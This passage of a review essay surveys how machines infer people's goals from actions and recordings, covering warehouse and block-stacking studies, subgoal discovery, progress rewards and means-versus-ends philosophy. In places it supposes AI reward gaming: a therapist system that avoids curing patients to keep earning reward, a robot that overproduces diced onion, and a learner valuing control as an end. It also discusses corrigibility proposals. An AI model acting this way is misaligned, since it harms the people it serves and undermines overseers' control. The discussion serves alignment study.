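However, a subgoal in this experiment is more like an errand than a means. Stopping at the market doesn't help anyone get home, so the detour is evidence of a separate purpose. Chopping an onion does help to make soup, so it isn't a detour for someone who wants only soup. The model can explain the chopping without a second goal, which is correct for most cooks, but only if soup is already one of its candidate goals and the model includes how people make it.

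The method is more useful for people who enjoy chopping. A cook who picks up the knife even though the tub is on the counter is taking a detour. In the earlier example, one such choice favoured chopping for its own sake by only 2.3 to 1. If the same cook made that choice on five evenings, and each counted as independent evidence, together they would favour it by about 62 to 1. The learner would also have to rule out other reasons for avoiding the tub, such as the taste of fresh onion.

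### An unknown number of lists

People often go to the same destination for different purposes on different days. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, studied this with a simulated warehouse where workers deliver items to one of three destinations. Each job has one or more lists of up to three items, and a worker follows one list per trip. Workers may also pick up extra items if this adds no steps.

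Twenty-nine people saw eight paths for each of 22 jobs and tried to work out how many lists each job had and what was on them. They couldn't simply write down every item a worker had collected, since workers picked up some items only because it was convenient.

The researchers' model doesn't fix the number of lists in advance. It sorts paths into groups that share a list, and a list that already explains many paths is more likely to get the next one. Before the model considers how well the Nth path fits, the chance that this path needs a new list is

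α / (N − 1 + α)

The researchers set α to 0.015, which gives the eighth path a prior chance of about 0.2% of starting a new list. Like Kautz's rule, this favours fewer explanations, but a path that fits the existing lists badly enough can still start a new one.

The model's answers correlated with people's at 0.973. The correlation was 0.644 for a version that treated each path separately and 0.495 for an alternative that assumed workers wanted everything they picked up. That assumption resembles the way some reward learners treat every final frame as a goal.

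As in the maze, a detour to an item was strong evidence that the item was on a list. But people and the model could sometimes identify a list without any detours, because a worker had chosen the same item too often for coincidence. For example, a worker choosing at random among three equally short routes would take the one past item 1 on all of six trips only once in 729 times. This kind of inference is useful for ordinary recordings, which contain few detours, but it requires several trips that serve the same purpose.

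Nakahashi and colleagues also simulated a helper that watched the start of a worker's trip, guessed an item the worker had yet to collect, and fetched it. After learning from a few earlier paths, a helper using their model did almost as well as one that knew the workers' lists. It didn't need to know why the workers wanted the items. The simulated workers always took the best route, though, and real workers would be harder to predict.

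### Guessing a word from a few blocks

A program can check every possible goal in a warehouse with nine items or a maze with a limited number of squares. But nobody can list everything a person might want an onion for, so in *open-ended* goal inference the system has to come up with possible goals as well as test them.

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues studied this in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), using a game in which a player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. An observer who sees the letters I, N and K in a stack might guess "pink". If the player then puts T on P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the player would have to move the T again to reach the P.

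The researchers' program repeats these two steps after every move:

1. A simple statistical model of letter sequences looks at the stacks and proposes a few words that would complete them.
2. A planner estimates how likely the person's moves would be if they were spelling each word. The program gives more weight to words that explain the moves well, corrects for how readily the first model proposes them, and keeps only a small sample.

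The first step takes what the person has already achieved and suggests ends that include it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compare this to seeing someone boil a kettle and thinking of tea. The second step discards suggested ends that would make the person's behaviour wasteful.

The program was tested on 16 scenarios, each with blocks that could spell between 145 and 807 words. One hundred people each watched eight scenarios and could add or remove guesses whenever the animation paused. On a measure of overlap with people's guesses, where 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.33 to 0.36. Checking every possible word gave 0.31, and proposing words without testing them gave 0.30 to 0.32. The program matched people most closely when it kept just two guesses at a time.

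These differences are small, and the researchers excluded 175 of the 800 responses because people never changed their guesses or never removed any. The exclusions were reasonable because the instructions asked people to update, but they may have made people look more like a program that keeps discarding guesses. A stronger result is that the program was about as accurate as the exhaustive search while using a fraction of the computation.

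In some scenarios, the first few moves seemed to spell one word but were only a means of building another. People and the program both held on to the wrong word for a while. In one scenario, both still gave a lot of weight to "atom" and "custom" after eight moves. So people, too, can mistake something built along the way for the goal. This can be hard to avoid. For example, "ink" is a complete word and also most of "pink", so a recording that stopped there would fit either goal.

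### Language models that propose ends

Letter statistics don't help in a kitchen, but large language models contain a lot of information about how people cook. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses one to generate candidate hypotheses. In one example, a colleague wants to book a restaurant for Alice's surprise birthday party but doesn't know what food she likes. The language model generates 20 hypotheses about her preferences, and inverse planning judges how likely each is given her actions. This combination gave the most probability to her true preferences. A baseline model put 62% on hypotheses that she preferred plain or comfort food.

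A language model can also propose the unlikely goals that EgoToM's designers deleted, such as teaching a class. A system that tests the model's proposals could give these goals a low prior and raise their probability if the cook held up each piece for someone else to see.

A separate testing step seems important. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) examines language models that choose between supplied goals on their own. In some of its examples, the model is given a single action and assigns every goal the same likelihood. This can be sensible, but in one case the model's output stated that the action suited goals with block O on block R, then scored all the goals equally. A planner would have distinguished those goals from any that the action made harder to reach.

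The methods in this section need different things in advance.

| Method | Possible ends | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Kautz | A complete list of End events | The steps of every plan |
| Ramírez and Geffner | A list of goals with priors | The starting situation, and what each action requires, changes and costs |
| Baker and colleagues | Marked places, or any square in the maze | The map, the cost of each move and how noisily the alien chooses |
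| Nakahashi and colleagues | Destinations and items, but not the number of lists | The map, the cost of each move and several paths for each job |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | A dictionary and the frequency of its words | Letter statistics and the rules for moving blocks |
| *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* | None, as a language model writes them | A description of the situation |

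The last method needs the least from its developers because the language model has already learned about people from text. Its proposals and priors therefore depend on how that text describes people, so it may miss an unusual cook's goal or assign it too low a probability.

Even with a perfect list of possible ends, a learner may not be able to tell which one a person is pursuing, because several can call for the same actions. A system that learns from old recordings can't ask the person, but *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that can. It keeps an open-ended set of possible long-term goals and asks a clarifying question when it expects the answer to be worth the interruption. If a kitchen robot gave a 39% probability that the cook's goal was soup and 41% that it was a chopped onion, it would learn a lot by asking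 what the onion was for. If it were already 95% sure of soup, it would do better not to interrupt.

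## Learning steps and goals from long recordings

Planner-based methods need someone to write down the possible ends or the rules of the kitchen. A system might learn these by itself from enough long recordings. A recording of a whole evening shows the chopped onion going into the pot and the soup going to the table, so a learner could work out that the chopping was a step towards the soup. Several methods build hierarchies of steps in this way, but the item at the top may not be what the person wanted.

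### Where one step ends and the next begins

To divide up a recording, a system needs some sign that a step has ended. *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) uses changes in movement. In its example from surgery, a row of stitches is ultimately judged by the scar. A robot learns little from a result that comes so late, so it helps to reward each even stitch. HIRL starts with a known test of success for the end, here the scar, and looks for the means, here the stitches.

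The method takes several demonstrations of one task and approximates the movement with simple linear rules. It marks every moment when the movement switches from one rule to another, and the moments that recur at similar places and times across the demonstrations become the subgoals. In a simulated parallel-parking task, the method used five demonstrations to find two intermediate subgoals for getting the car into the right position and at the right angle before it reversed.

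HIRL then keeps a list with a 0 or 1 for each subgoal. An entry changes to 1 when the car reaches that subgoal, but only if the previous entry is already 1. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward that depends on the car's situation and on this list. After 1,250 practice runs, a car trained with this reward parked successfully 93% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. When the researchers hid the car's speed from the learner, the success rates after 2,000 runs were 86% for HIRL and less than 10% for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The right move at a given spot depends on whether the car has already pulled forward, and the list records this.

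Extra subgoals don't always help. In a maze with only one route, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning was already enough to learn the route, and adding subgoals made learning 60% slower.

A system can find the steps in a single long video if it compares images instead of movements. *Universal Visual Decomposer* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the distances that VIP and similar systems learn to measure between images. In a short video of one action, the distance to the last frame falls steadily. In a long video it often doesn't, because systems trained on short clips don't learn how one step relates to a later one. The method uses the points where the steady fall is interrupted to divide the video into steps.

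It starts with the last frame as the goal and works backwards for as long as each earlier frame is further from that goal. The first frame that breaks this pattern becomes the previous subgoal, and the search starts again from there. Suppose a soup video has six frames with these distances:

| Frame | Distance to soup in a bowl | Distance to chopped onion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole onion | 7 | 5 |
| Half-chopped onion | 8 | 2 |
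| Chopped onion | 6 | 0 |
| Onion in the pot | 9 | |
| Soup simmering | 5 | |
| Soup in a bowl | 0 | |

As we go backwards from the bowl, the distance rises from 0 to 5 to 9 and then drops to 6, so the program makes the chopped onion a subgoal. From there the distance rises all the way back to the first frame. The program also smooths the distances and keeps subgoals a minimum time apart, since real distances are noisy.

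In a simulated kitchen, a robot guided by one video had to open a microwave, move a kettle, flip a light switch and slide a cabinet door. When its reward was based only on the distance to the last frame, it never completed the sequence. With the subgoals, it succeeded about 65% of the time on average over three training runs, and every time in the best one.

### Skipping a step that is already done

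A robot that has learned a step only as a means should skip it when it isn't needed, just as a cook making soup might skip the chopping if the onion is already chopped. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this on a real robot arm. The robot had learned three tasks from about 100 demonstrations each: pouring fries onto a plate and putting the bowl on a rack, putting an apple in an oven, and folding a cloth. In the test, part of the work was already done; for example, the fries were on the plate from the start.

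With subgoals, the robot completed 5 of 20 attempts with the fries, 5 of 20 with the apple and 3 of 20 with the cloth. A robot trained only towards the last frame completed none. These success rates are low, but they show that a robot can learn a step without becoming committed to carrying it out. It may have done this by matching pictures, because a plate of fries looks the same however the fries got there, and matching the result is right for a step that is purely a means.

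### When the recording stops early

Zhang and colleagues write that the last frame of a demonstration is "naturally a goal". This is reasonable when someone records a robot doing a set task and stops the camera at the end, but it works less well for everyday activity. In one of their example videos, someone opens a drawer, picks up a charger, plugs it in, switches on a power strip and partly closes the drawer. Because the method starts from the last frame, it treats the partly closed drawer as the final goal and plugging in the charger as a step towards it.

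If the soup video stopped at the chopped onion, the program would treat the chopped onion as the final goal. It searches only earlier frames for the steps leading up to the onion, so it would list the same steps as it does for the full video, and nothing in the output would show that the soup was missing.

Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) do allow for this problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, pointing out that a recording may end before the person reaches the goal. In their model, the person aims each decision at a subgoal, a single state that carries a reward. Like the number of lists in the warehouse model, the number of subgoals is not fixed in advance. Decisions close together in time or space are more likely to share a subgoal.

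The usual softmax rule favors goals near the end of the recording. Suppose a goal is worth 1 on arrival, the discount is 0.9 and β is 3. Suppose also that a step in the wrong direction makes the trip two steps longer. If the goal is one step away, the right move is worth 0.9 and the wrong one 0.73, so the person makes the right move with probability 63%. If the goal is 20 steps away, the values are 0.12 and 0.10, and the probability is only 52%. A move towards both goals is therefore better evidence for the near one, only because the distant reward is discounted more.

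Šošić and colleagues remove most of this effect by rescaling the values of the available actions:

Q•(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − lowest Q in s) / (highest Q in s − lowest Q in s)

The best action now scores 1 and the worst scores 0, however far away the goal is. In the example, the right move has a probability of 95% for both goals, so the learner no longer rates the near goal as more likely.

This lets the learner place a goal beyond the end of the recording, but it doesn't determine which goal. In one example, a path leads towards three corridors, and the model gives a high probability to every place in all three. That is reasonable. For a clip of someone chopping, the equivalent would be a high probability for soup, salad and a cooking lesson.

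Allowing goals outside the recording also helps a model handle interruptions. Šošić and colleagues illustrate this with someone who heads for a goal, gets distracted and then carries on. If a goal has to be a place the person visited, the model needs separate goals for the stretches before and after the distraction. If the goal can be somewhere else, one distant goal can explain both stretches. The model could then infer that a cook who answers the phone halfway through the chopping is making the same soup before and after the call.

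To do this, the model needs a complete list of states and what each action leads to, which nobody has for a real kitchen. The evidence for its accuracy also comes only from goals reached during the recording. The researchers guided a robot arm by hand through eight movements, marked the segments themselves and took the end of each segment as the correct subgoal. They limited the possible subgoals to places the arm had visited. The model's errors in locating the subgoals were over 70% smaller on average than those of an earlier method by Michini and How. In one task, the arm went round a set of markers and returned to its starting point, so the model found a cycle of subgoals with no final one.

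### Goals, steps and substeps

Developers can ask people to label the levels instead of having a program infer them. For *Ego4D Goal-Step* (Song, Byrne and colleagues, 2023), annotators chose from 319 goals to label 7,353 Ego4D recordings totaling 2,807 hours. In 851 cooking videos, they also marked steps and substeps.

| Level | Example | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Making omelet with toasted bread | 19.6 minutes |
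| Step | Toast bread | 50.0 seconds |
| Substep | Add butter to skillet | 19.5 seconds |

Annotators watched full-length videos because, as Song and colleagues note, a clip of someone boiling salted water doesn't show that they are making pasta. For each step, they filled in the template "the camera wearer did X in order to Y" and gave priority to Y. They also marked whether the step was essential, optional or irrelevant to the goal, as answering the phone is to cooking. About 9% of the steps and substeps in the training data were irrelevant. A learner with these labels wouldn't treat the phone call as part of cooking, a mistake that several reward learners could make.

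Song and colleagues trained standard models of the time to find the labelled stretches. The best scored 45.9 out of 100 for goals and 14.0 for steps. A separate test on live video varied how much of the past the model could use. Accuracy for goals improved noticeably when the model's long-term memory reached 256 seconds or more, while accuracy for steps stopped improving once its short-term memory reached about 8 seconds. Longer context therefore helps a model identify which of many dishes someone is making, perhaps because several recipes start with the same ingredients.

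Training on steps and substeps together improved the results for both. Adding goals didn't help, and the score for finding goals fell from 42.2 to 37.1. The researchers suggest this was partly because they had only 583 examples of goals, compared with some 32,000 steps and substeps. So the models learned something about how small steps make up larger ones, but not how steps serve a goal, which is what interpreting the onion clip requires.

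The goals are almost titles for the videos. The 7,353 videos contain 7,546 goal segments, which cover 88% of the footage. Nobody asked the people filming what they were trying to achieve. Goals in other collections have different lengths. *Open-ended Hierarchical Streaming Video Understanding with Vision Language Models* (2025) reconstructs the same three levels for two of them and reports an average goal length of 8.3 minutes for EPIC-KITCHENS and 5.1 for Ego-Exo4D. The people filmed for Ego4D probably didn't have purposes that reached three times further ahead than those of the people in these two collections.

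### Actions that occur together

Labelling the goals and steps took roughly 10,000 hours of work, so a method that finds them without labels would be useful. In *HiERO*, Peirone, Pistilli and Averta (2025) try to do this with Ego4D's ordinary narration. They match each short stretch of video to all the captions within a window around it, not just one. Actions that people tend to do close together therefore get similar embeddings. A clustering program then groups similar stretches, even if they are far apart in the recording. If someone alternates between chopping vegetables and boiling water, the program can separate preparing the vegetables from cooking the pasta.

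On a collection of videos covering 16 tasks, HiERO scored 44.5 out of 100 for finding the steps, compared with 32.0 for the best earlier method. Clustering the embeddings of an existing model without HiERO's training scored 40.0, so most of the gain came from grouping similar actions, and less came from what HiERO learned about which actions belong together.

In many of its mistakes on the Goal-Step videos, it confused a step with part of a step, such as "cook or prepare the vegetables" with "cut the pepper". Peirone and colleagues blame the labels, since cutting a pepper can reasonably count as either.

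HiERO shares HierVL's problem that similar embeddings don't show which actions help to make the soup. Cooks often wash up while it simmers, for example, so washing up and simmering may have similar embeddings. Similarity also has no direction, so it can show that chopping and simmering belong together, but not that the chopping is for the simmering.

### Paying for each step once

A hierarchy can prevent some bad behaviour even if its top level is wrong. The agent that chopped onions forever earned reward for every moment of chopping. If the reward depends instead on how far the whole task has advanced, a second bowl of chopped onion earns nothing, because it doesn't bring the soup closer to being finished.

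HIRL's list has this effect because reaching a subgoal a second time doesn't change the list. Universal Visual Decomposer switches to the next subgoal once the robot gets close enough to the current one. Some newer reward models also track stages. Liang and colleagues give SARM as an example of a system that estimates a task's stage and progress. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 method by Kim and colleagues that builds rewards from the subtasks it detects.

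Language models have made it possible to do this without any demonstration of the task. In *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model receives an instruction and a description of the rooms and objects, and writes an ordered list of subgoals. A vision-language model compares the robot's camera images with this list and estimates progress from 0 to 1. The robot earns a reward only when the estimate exceeds its previous maximum:

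reward = new highest progress − previous highest progress

Suppose the list for making soup has five subgoals of equal weight, and chopping the onion is the first.

| What happens | Progress | Highest so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot chops an onion | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| It chops a second onion | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| It knocks all the pieces onto the floor | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| It chops another onion | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
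| It puts the pieces in the pot | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The rewards can never add up to more than 1, so a robot can't gain by repeating a step. But it loses nothing by knocking the onion onto the floor, whereas VIP's reward would subtract points.

The rule is also sensitive to mistakes. If the vision-language model wrongly estimates progress at 0.9 early on, the robot gets no more reward until its real progress exceeds 0.9. Yong and colleagues therefore compare each estimate with those just before and after it and discard isolated peaks.

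Tests of the method used simulated houses and started from a robot control program that had already learned from demonstrations. The table shows the success rates with only a reward for completing the task, and with the subgoals, a reward for confident choices of action, or both added to it.

| Task | Completion only | With subgoals | With confidence | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object and pick it up | 65.2% | 68.0% | 69.2% | 70.7% |
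| Find a named object | 85.0% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 87.6% |
| Find an object with a given use, such as something to sit on | 79.7% | 89.0% | 89.7% | 90.1% |

The subgoals helped, but the confidence reward, which involves no hierarchy, helped about as much. The subgoals had a clearer effect on speed. On the first task, a score that combines success with the number of steps taken rose from 54.7 to 63.8 with subgoals and to 60.4 with the confidence reward.

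These gains are weak evidence about whether the rule prevents repetition, because the robot received the subgoal reward only for the first 200,000 of 20 to 50 million training steps. That phase trained only the critic, which predicts future reward. The main training then used the reward for completing the task, with or without the confidence reward.

A critic's prediction seems a sensible place to represent the value of a means. Chopped onion is valuable because of what it leads to, and the prediction can reflect this without making the onion rewarding in itself. If chopping stops leading to soup, further training can correct the prediction. But this works only if the reward for the finished task is right.

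### What is at the top

These methods divide an activity into steps, but its final goal comes from another source. None of them finds a person's end, in the sense of something wanted for its own sake.

| Method | How it finds the steps | What is at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnan and colleagues | Changes in movement that demonstrations share | A test of success that the researchers supply |
| Šošić and colleagues | Stretches of behaviour that aim at the same state | Usually the last subgoal, though a cycle has none |
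| Universal Visual Decomposer | Frames where the distance to a later goal stops falling | The last frame |
| Song and colleagues | Annotators mark them | An annotator's name for the activity |
| Peirone and colleagues | Actions that often occur together | The largest groups of actions |
| Yong and colleagues | A language model lists them | The instruction |

As recordings get longer, the highest goal the system can infer changes from chopped onion to soup, and then to a dinner with a friend. Each new goal explains the steps and goals below it, but the system has no explanation for the new goal itself.

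A system that works from an instruction depends on the user to state the goal at the right level. Suppose someone tells a robot to make onion soup and doesn't mention that this is a cooking lesson. A language model could write a good list of steps, from peeling the onions to serving the soup, that leaves out the pupil. Liang and colleagues warn that a reward model that breaks a task down wrongly can still produce a smoothly rising score, but for the wrong procedure. Here the score would rise to 1 as the robot finished the soup, even if the pupil was still peeling the first onion.

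## Which level of goal a learner should adopt

The robot that finishes the soup while the pupil is still peeling has adopted the goal of making dinner, when the pupil is there to learn to cook. Developers could try to build a learner that works out what people ultimately want. Or they could decide that a kitchen assistant is useful enough if it helps with whatever people are trying to do at the moment.

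### Narrow and ambitious value learning

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes these options as two ends of a spectrum. An **ambitious** value learner works out what a person wants in the very long run, so it could go on pursuing their goals if they died tomorrow. Over months or years, it might do things the person would never have thought of, because it expects those things to serve the person better.

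A **narrow** value learner infers the subgoals and instrumental values behind what a person is doing now. It learns, for example, that they want an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or that they want to fix a bug without causing new ones. It may correct what the person would recognise as errors, but it doesn't replace their short-term goals with very different ones.

Christiano thinks ambitious learning is hard for reasons that longer recordings wouldn't remove. People are unsure how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and they answer simple questions about it inconsistently. In many such cases, there may be no single thing they want.

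*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026) adds that an AI system can change people's goals, and that nobody has a good definition that separates manipulation from advice. Suppose an assistant mentions how much salt is in the soup, and the cook decides to make a salad instead. The assistant has changed the goal it was supposed to serve, but it has probably done nothing wrong.

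Christiano himself raises the main objection to the narrow approach. A very capable machine could make much better plans than people do, and in the long run we will want to use those plans. He answers that people's clear instrumental goals include gaining resources, understanding what they want and staying in control of their AI systems. A machine could pursue these goals as cleverly as it can and leave people to decide what the resources are for. It could also help people avoid errors in thinking about what they want, and people with good assistants could make far more sophisticated plans of their own. He expects this to make powerful systems much easier to control, but says the relationship isn't yet well understood.

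Narrow learning still requires more than the reward learners described earlier provide. Both of Christiano's examples include a condition, such as not causing new bugs, but a system that has learned only to produce diced onion hasn't learned any such condition.

### Cocoa for a cake

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, explain where such conditions could come from. They imagine a baker who cares only about baking one chocolate cake and has to get cocoa first. The baker doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, but if it melts while the baker is out buying cocoa, there will be no cake. So the goal of getting cocoa comes with implicit constraints, because the baker must not ruin anything else the cake needs.

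The constraints become broader in a restaurant, where a chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order. A chef who bakes a cake for the sake of the restaurant avoids wasting ingredients that other likely dishes might need, and puts the eggs back where the other chefs expect them. Every dish needs clean plates and counter space, so the chef has reason to keep them available to everyone rather than hoard them.

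Wentworth and Lorell then suggest leaving out the terminal goal. An AI system could treat all its goals as means and avoid interfering with the things that most plans need. They hope this would make it **corrigible**, meaning roughly that it wouldn't resist people who want to correct it or switch it off.

One objection in the comments on the post is that the chefs work for the same restaurant, so they have a reason to be considerate that an AI system might lack. Another is that a chef's constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. The proposal seems to protect those whose needs resemble the ones the system is tracking, so somebody still has to decide whose plans count. Wentworth and Lorell reply that the constraints should be much the same for many different final goals, but they describe this as a hand-wavy picture they haven't yet formalised.

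Another commenter distinguishes two ways to protect the rest of a plan. An agent can check each action against the final goal, which requires having one, or it can restrict itself to small, reversible changes. The commenter expects such restrictions to be either too easy to get around or so strict that they paralyse the agent. Even dicing an onion, for example, is irreversible. The commenter prefers an agent that asks the person in charge when an action looks unusually hard to reverse.

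Even if Wentworth and Lorell are right, their argument doesn't support a learner that takes the last frame of a clip as its goal. A reward for diced onion makes diced onion a terminal goal for the agent, even if it was only a means for the cook. The friendly constraints come from the larger plan, which the reward leaves out.

### When the chocolate is gone

Yudkowsky observes in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that people usually don't drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone. They skip the step because they know its purpose. A system that has learned only the step would still make the drive, and would still chop an onion when a tub of chopped onion was beside it.

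A learner that picks up a step without its purpose can also overcount value. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* points out that the value of a means depends on what happens later, so adding up the value of every step may count the same good more than once. In the earlier soup example, chopped onion was worth 1.11 and onion in the pot 1.23, but only because they led to soup worth 1.23. A learner that treated all three as good in themselves would value one pot of soup at about 3.6.

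In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, and the right way to help her depends on why. If she prefers the taste, an assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream. A learner that infers only that Alice wants vegetables will give the wrong help in one of these cases.

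They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A system that has learned to value the short periods could keep asking for one minute at a time and never cure the patient, because a cured patient would stop coming and the system would earn no more reward.

Money and control may be especially easy to mistake for ends because so many plans need them. A learner that observes thousands of people will find that nearly all of them earn money but spend it on very different things. The explanation that they all want money for its own sake is simpler than one with thousands of separate purposes, and it predicts what they do on most working days just as well.

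This is a problem for Christiano's defence of narrow learning, which relies on goals of this kind. He answers that the resources would remain under people's control, but acknowledges that the system would need to learn a robust concept of "meaningful control". If it learned to value control as an end, it might keep someone in charge of decisions they would rather hand over.

### What a wrong goal costs

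In *Watch-And-Help*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2021) measured what happens when a helper gets the goal wrong. An AI agent, Bob, watches a simulated person, Alice, do a household task and then has to help her do the same task in a different apartment. The review *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) still describes *Watch-And-Help* as an important benchmark.

Each goal is an arrangement of objects, such as two plates and a wine glass on the dinner table. The results table shows how well models inferred these goals from different kinds of evidence. Precision is the share of inferred items that were correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the model inferred.

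| Evidence from the demonstration | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Alice could see throughout | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Only her last view | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Her actions | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When given only the last view, the model missed a quarter of the goal, probably because Alice wasn't looking at everything she had arranged. Learners that rely on a final frame could miss parts of a goal for the same reason. The models also had an advantage over video learners because they received lists of objects and actions instead of pictures.

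Inference was much worse when a task combined two activities, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes. Precision fell to 0.68 and recall to 0.64. Alice completed 95.4% of these tasks by herself but only 88.6% with Bob's help, so she failed about two and a half times as often. Bob's help still produced an overall speedup of 21%, so a task of 121 steps would take about 100.

When Puig and colleagues gave Bob random goals, he often undid what Alice had done. His goals conflicted with hers in 40% of all episodes, and in 65% of those that involved groceries or preparing a meal. When Bob acted at random instead, he made no reliable difference to her. A wrong goal did more harm when Bob could plan, because he was able to carry it out.

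Twelve real people also worked with Bob. They succeeded more often with the random-goal version than the simulated Alice did, because they noticed the conflict and finished other parts of the task first. So people can partly compensate for a misguided helper, but they have to plan around it as well as do the task.

A follow-up study tested a more cautious helper. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, had it infer the goal while the person was already working. It keeps up to 20 guesses about the goal and discards those that don't fit the person's actions. It then looks for a subgoal that many of the remaining guesses share. Leaving out a term that discourages unnecessary changes to the home, it scores each subgoal as

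(share of guesses that need it × steps saved) − steps the helper spends

Suppose all 20 guesses require a chopped onion but only 12 require a pot of stock. Either one would take the cook 10 steps to prepare and the helper 4. The onion scores 1 × 6 − 4 = 2, and the stock scores 0.6 × 6 − 4 = −0.4. The helper therefore chops the onion and leaves the stock alone until it knows more. In one of the study's examples, the helper doesn't know which table the person is setting, so it hands them the plates.

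This helper worked faster than all the alternatives except one that knew the true goal. Another alternative, based on **empowerment** (increasing someone's ability to reach many different goals), ignored what the person was doing and worked on the subgoal most common among randomly chosen goals. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues that many human motives, even fun, derive from empowerment, so a system that increased people's options might not need to know their ends. But the empowerment-based helper gave little speedup in the household tasks.

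That result also gives some reason to doubt that the assistant Wentworth and Lorell propose, which has no final goal, could work well. The evidence is indirect, because the study measured speed and their proposal is mainly about avoiding harm.

These experiments support Christiano on one point. Bob can set the table even though he doesn't know who is coming to dinner. But he does need to know the goal of the whole task. If he had learned only that Alice wanted a fork in her hand, he would have been little help.

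### Where the chain of purposes stops

So far, both sides have assumed that people have ends, even if learners don't need them. Aristotle gives an argument for this in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, the chain would go on forever and our desire would be empty. So there must be something that we want for its own sake, and he identifies the highest such thing as happiness, or living well. (Anscombe objected that every chain could end somewhere without all of them ending in the same place.)

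This conclusion doesn't help a learner much. If happiness is the ultimate goal in the onion clip, it is also the ultimate goal in every other clip, and a robot can't use it to decide whether to pick up a knife.

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes a related puzzle. A system seems to need some further standard to judge one supposedly final value against another. If a cook chooses between friendship and rest by asking which makes for a better life, then a better life looks like the real end, and friendship and rest look like means to it.

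Aristotle also makes a point more useful for reward learning, which is that something can be both a means and an end. He says we choose pleasure and honour for their own sake, but also because we expect them to make us happy. He adds that the end is sometimes a product and sometimes the activity itself. For example, someone making soup may want the soup or may want to cook.

Means can also turn into ends over time. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill gives the example of money, which people first want for what it buys. Many come to want it for itself, and their desire to have it can be stronger than their desire to spend it. Mill argues that for them, money has become part of happiness instead of a means to it.

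The psychologist Gordon Allport made this a general claim in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). In one of his examples, a former sailor may have first gone to sea to earn a living, but he still longs for the sea now that he is a rich banker. Marklund and colleagues mention a similar idea from evolutionary biology, which explains why people seem to have built-in desires for food and play although these serve reproduction only indirectly.

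The banker's original reason for wanting the sea no longer explains what he does. He may now want it for a new reason, such as the company or the memories, in which case it would still be a means. A recording of him sailing wouldn't settle whether it is.

A longer history may not show why a person does something now. Suppose someone started cooking to save money and now does it because they love it. A system with ten years of recordings could trace the cooking back to when money was short and recommend a cheap canteen. The better test is what the person does now that the original reason has gone.

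### Cooking for dinner and for pleasure

Many actions serve more than one goal, as when someone cooks both to have dinner and to enjoy cooking. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues call this **multifinality** in their theory of goal systems (2002), in which goals and means form a network. Köpetz and colleagues (2011) found that people accept fewer ways of reaching a goal when they have other goals in mind. Someone who wants to enjoy cooking, for example, would rule out a ready meal even though it would provide dinner.

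Suppose the cook in the soup example has a second end, the pleasure of chopping, which adds 0.5 to the usual reward for soup whenever the cook chops. In the kitchen with the tub, chopping is now worth 1.5 and using the tub is still worth 1.11, so the cook chops with probability 0.76, compared with 0.42 for a cook who wants only soup. Seeing the cook chop on one evening therefore favours the second end by less than 2 to 1.

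Now suppose that there is no tub, and a robot dices the only onion before the cook gets to it.

| What the cook wants | Value without help | Value with help | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 1.00 | 1.11 | +0.11 |
| Soup and the pleasure of chopping | 1.50 | 1.11 | −0.39 |

Chopping the onion for the cook does harm on average if there is more than a 22% chance that the cook enjoys chopping. A learner that assigns a 75% probability to the cook wanting only soup should therefore still leave the onion alone. If it reported only the most likely end, it would omit the possibility that should stop it from helping.

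*Smart Help* (2024) illustrates the same problem with a robot that completes a task but leaves the person dissatisfied because its help is too intrusive. The paper proposes that the robot should work out what the person can do alone and help only with the part that is holding them up. That would protect some of the pleasure of cooking, but people may also enjoy the part they need help with. For example, a cook with a sore wrist may be slow at chopping and still want to do it.

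A system that rewards diced onion rewards the wrong thing, even when chopping is an end in itself for the cook. Defenders of simpler reward learners could reply that the system is at least partly right in that case. But the cook enjoys dicing, and a reward that depends only on the state of the onion is the same whoever does the chopping, so a robot could earn it by filling the kitchen with diced onion while giving the cook none of that enjoyment.

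The distinction between means and ends is useful even when the two overlap. *Intrinsic values*, a University of Hong Kong teaching page, points out that the same thing can have both instrumental and intrinsic value without the two being the same. We can ask how much of a cook's interest in chopping would remain if there were no soup to make. Some cooks would lose all interest, while others would keep most of it.

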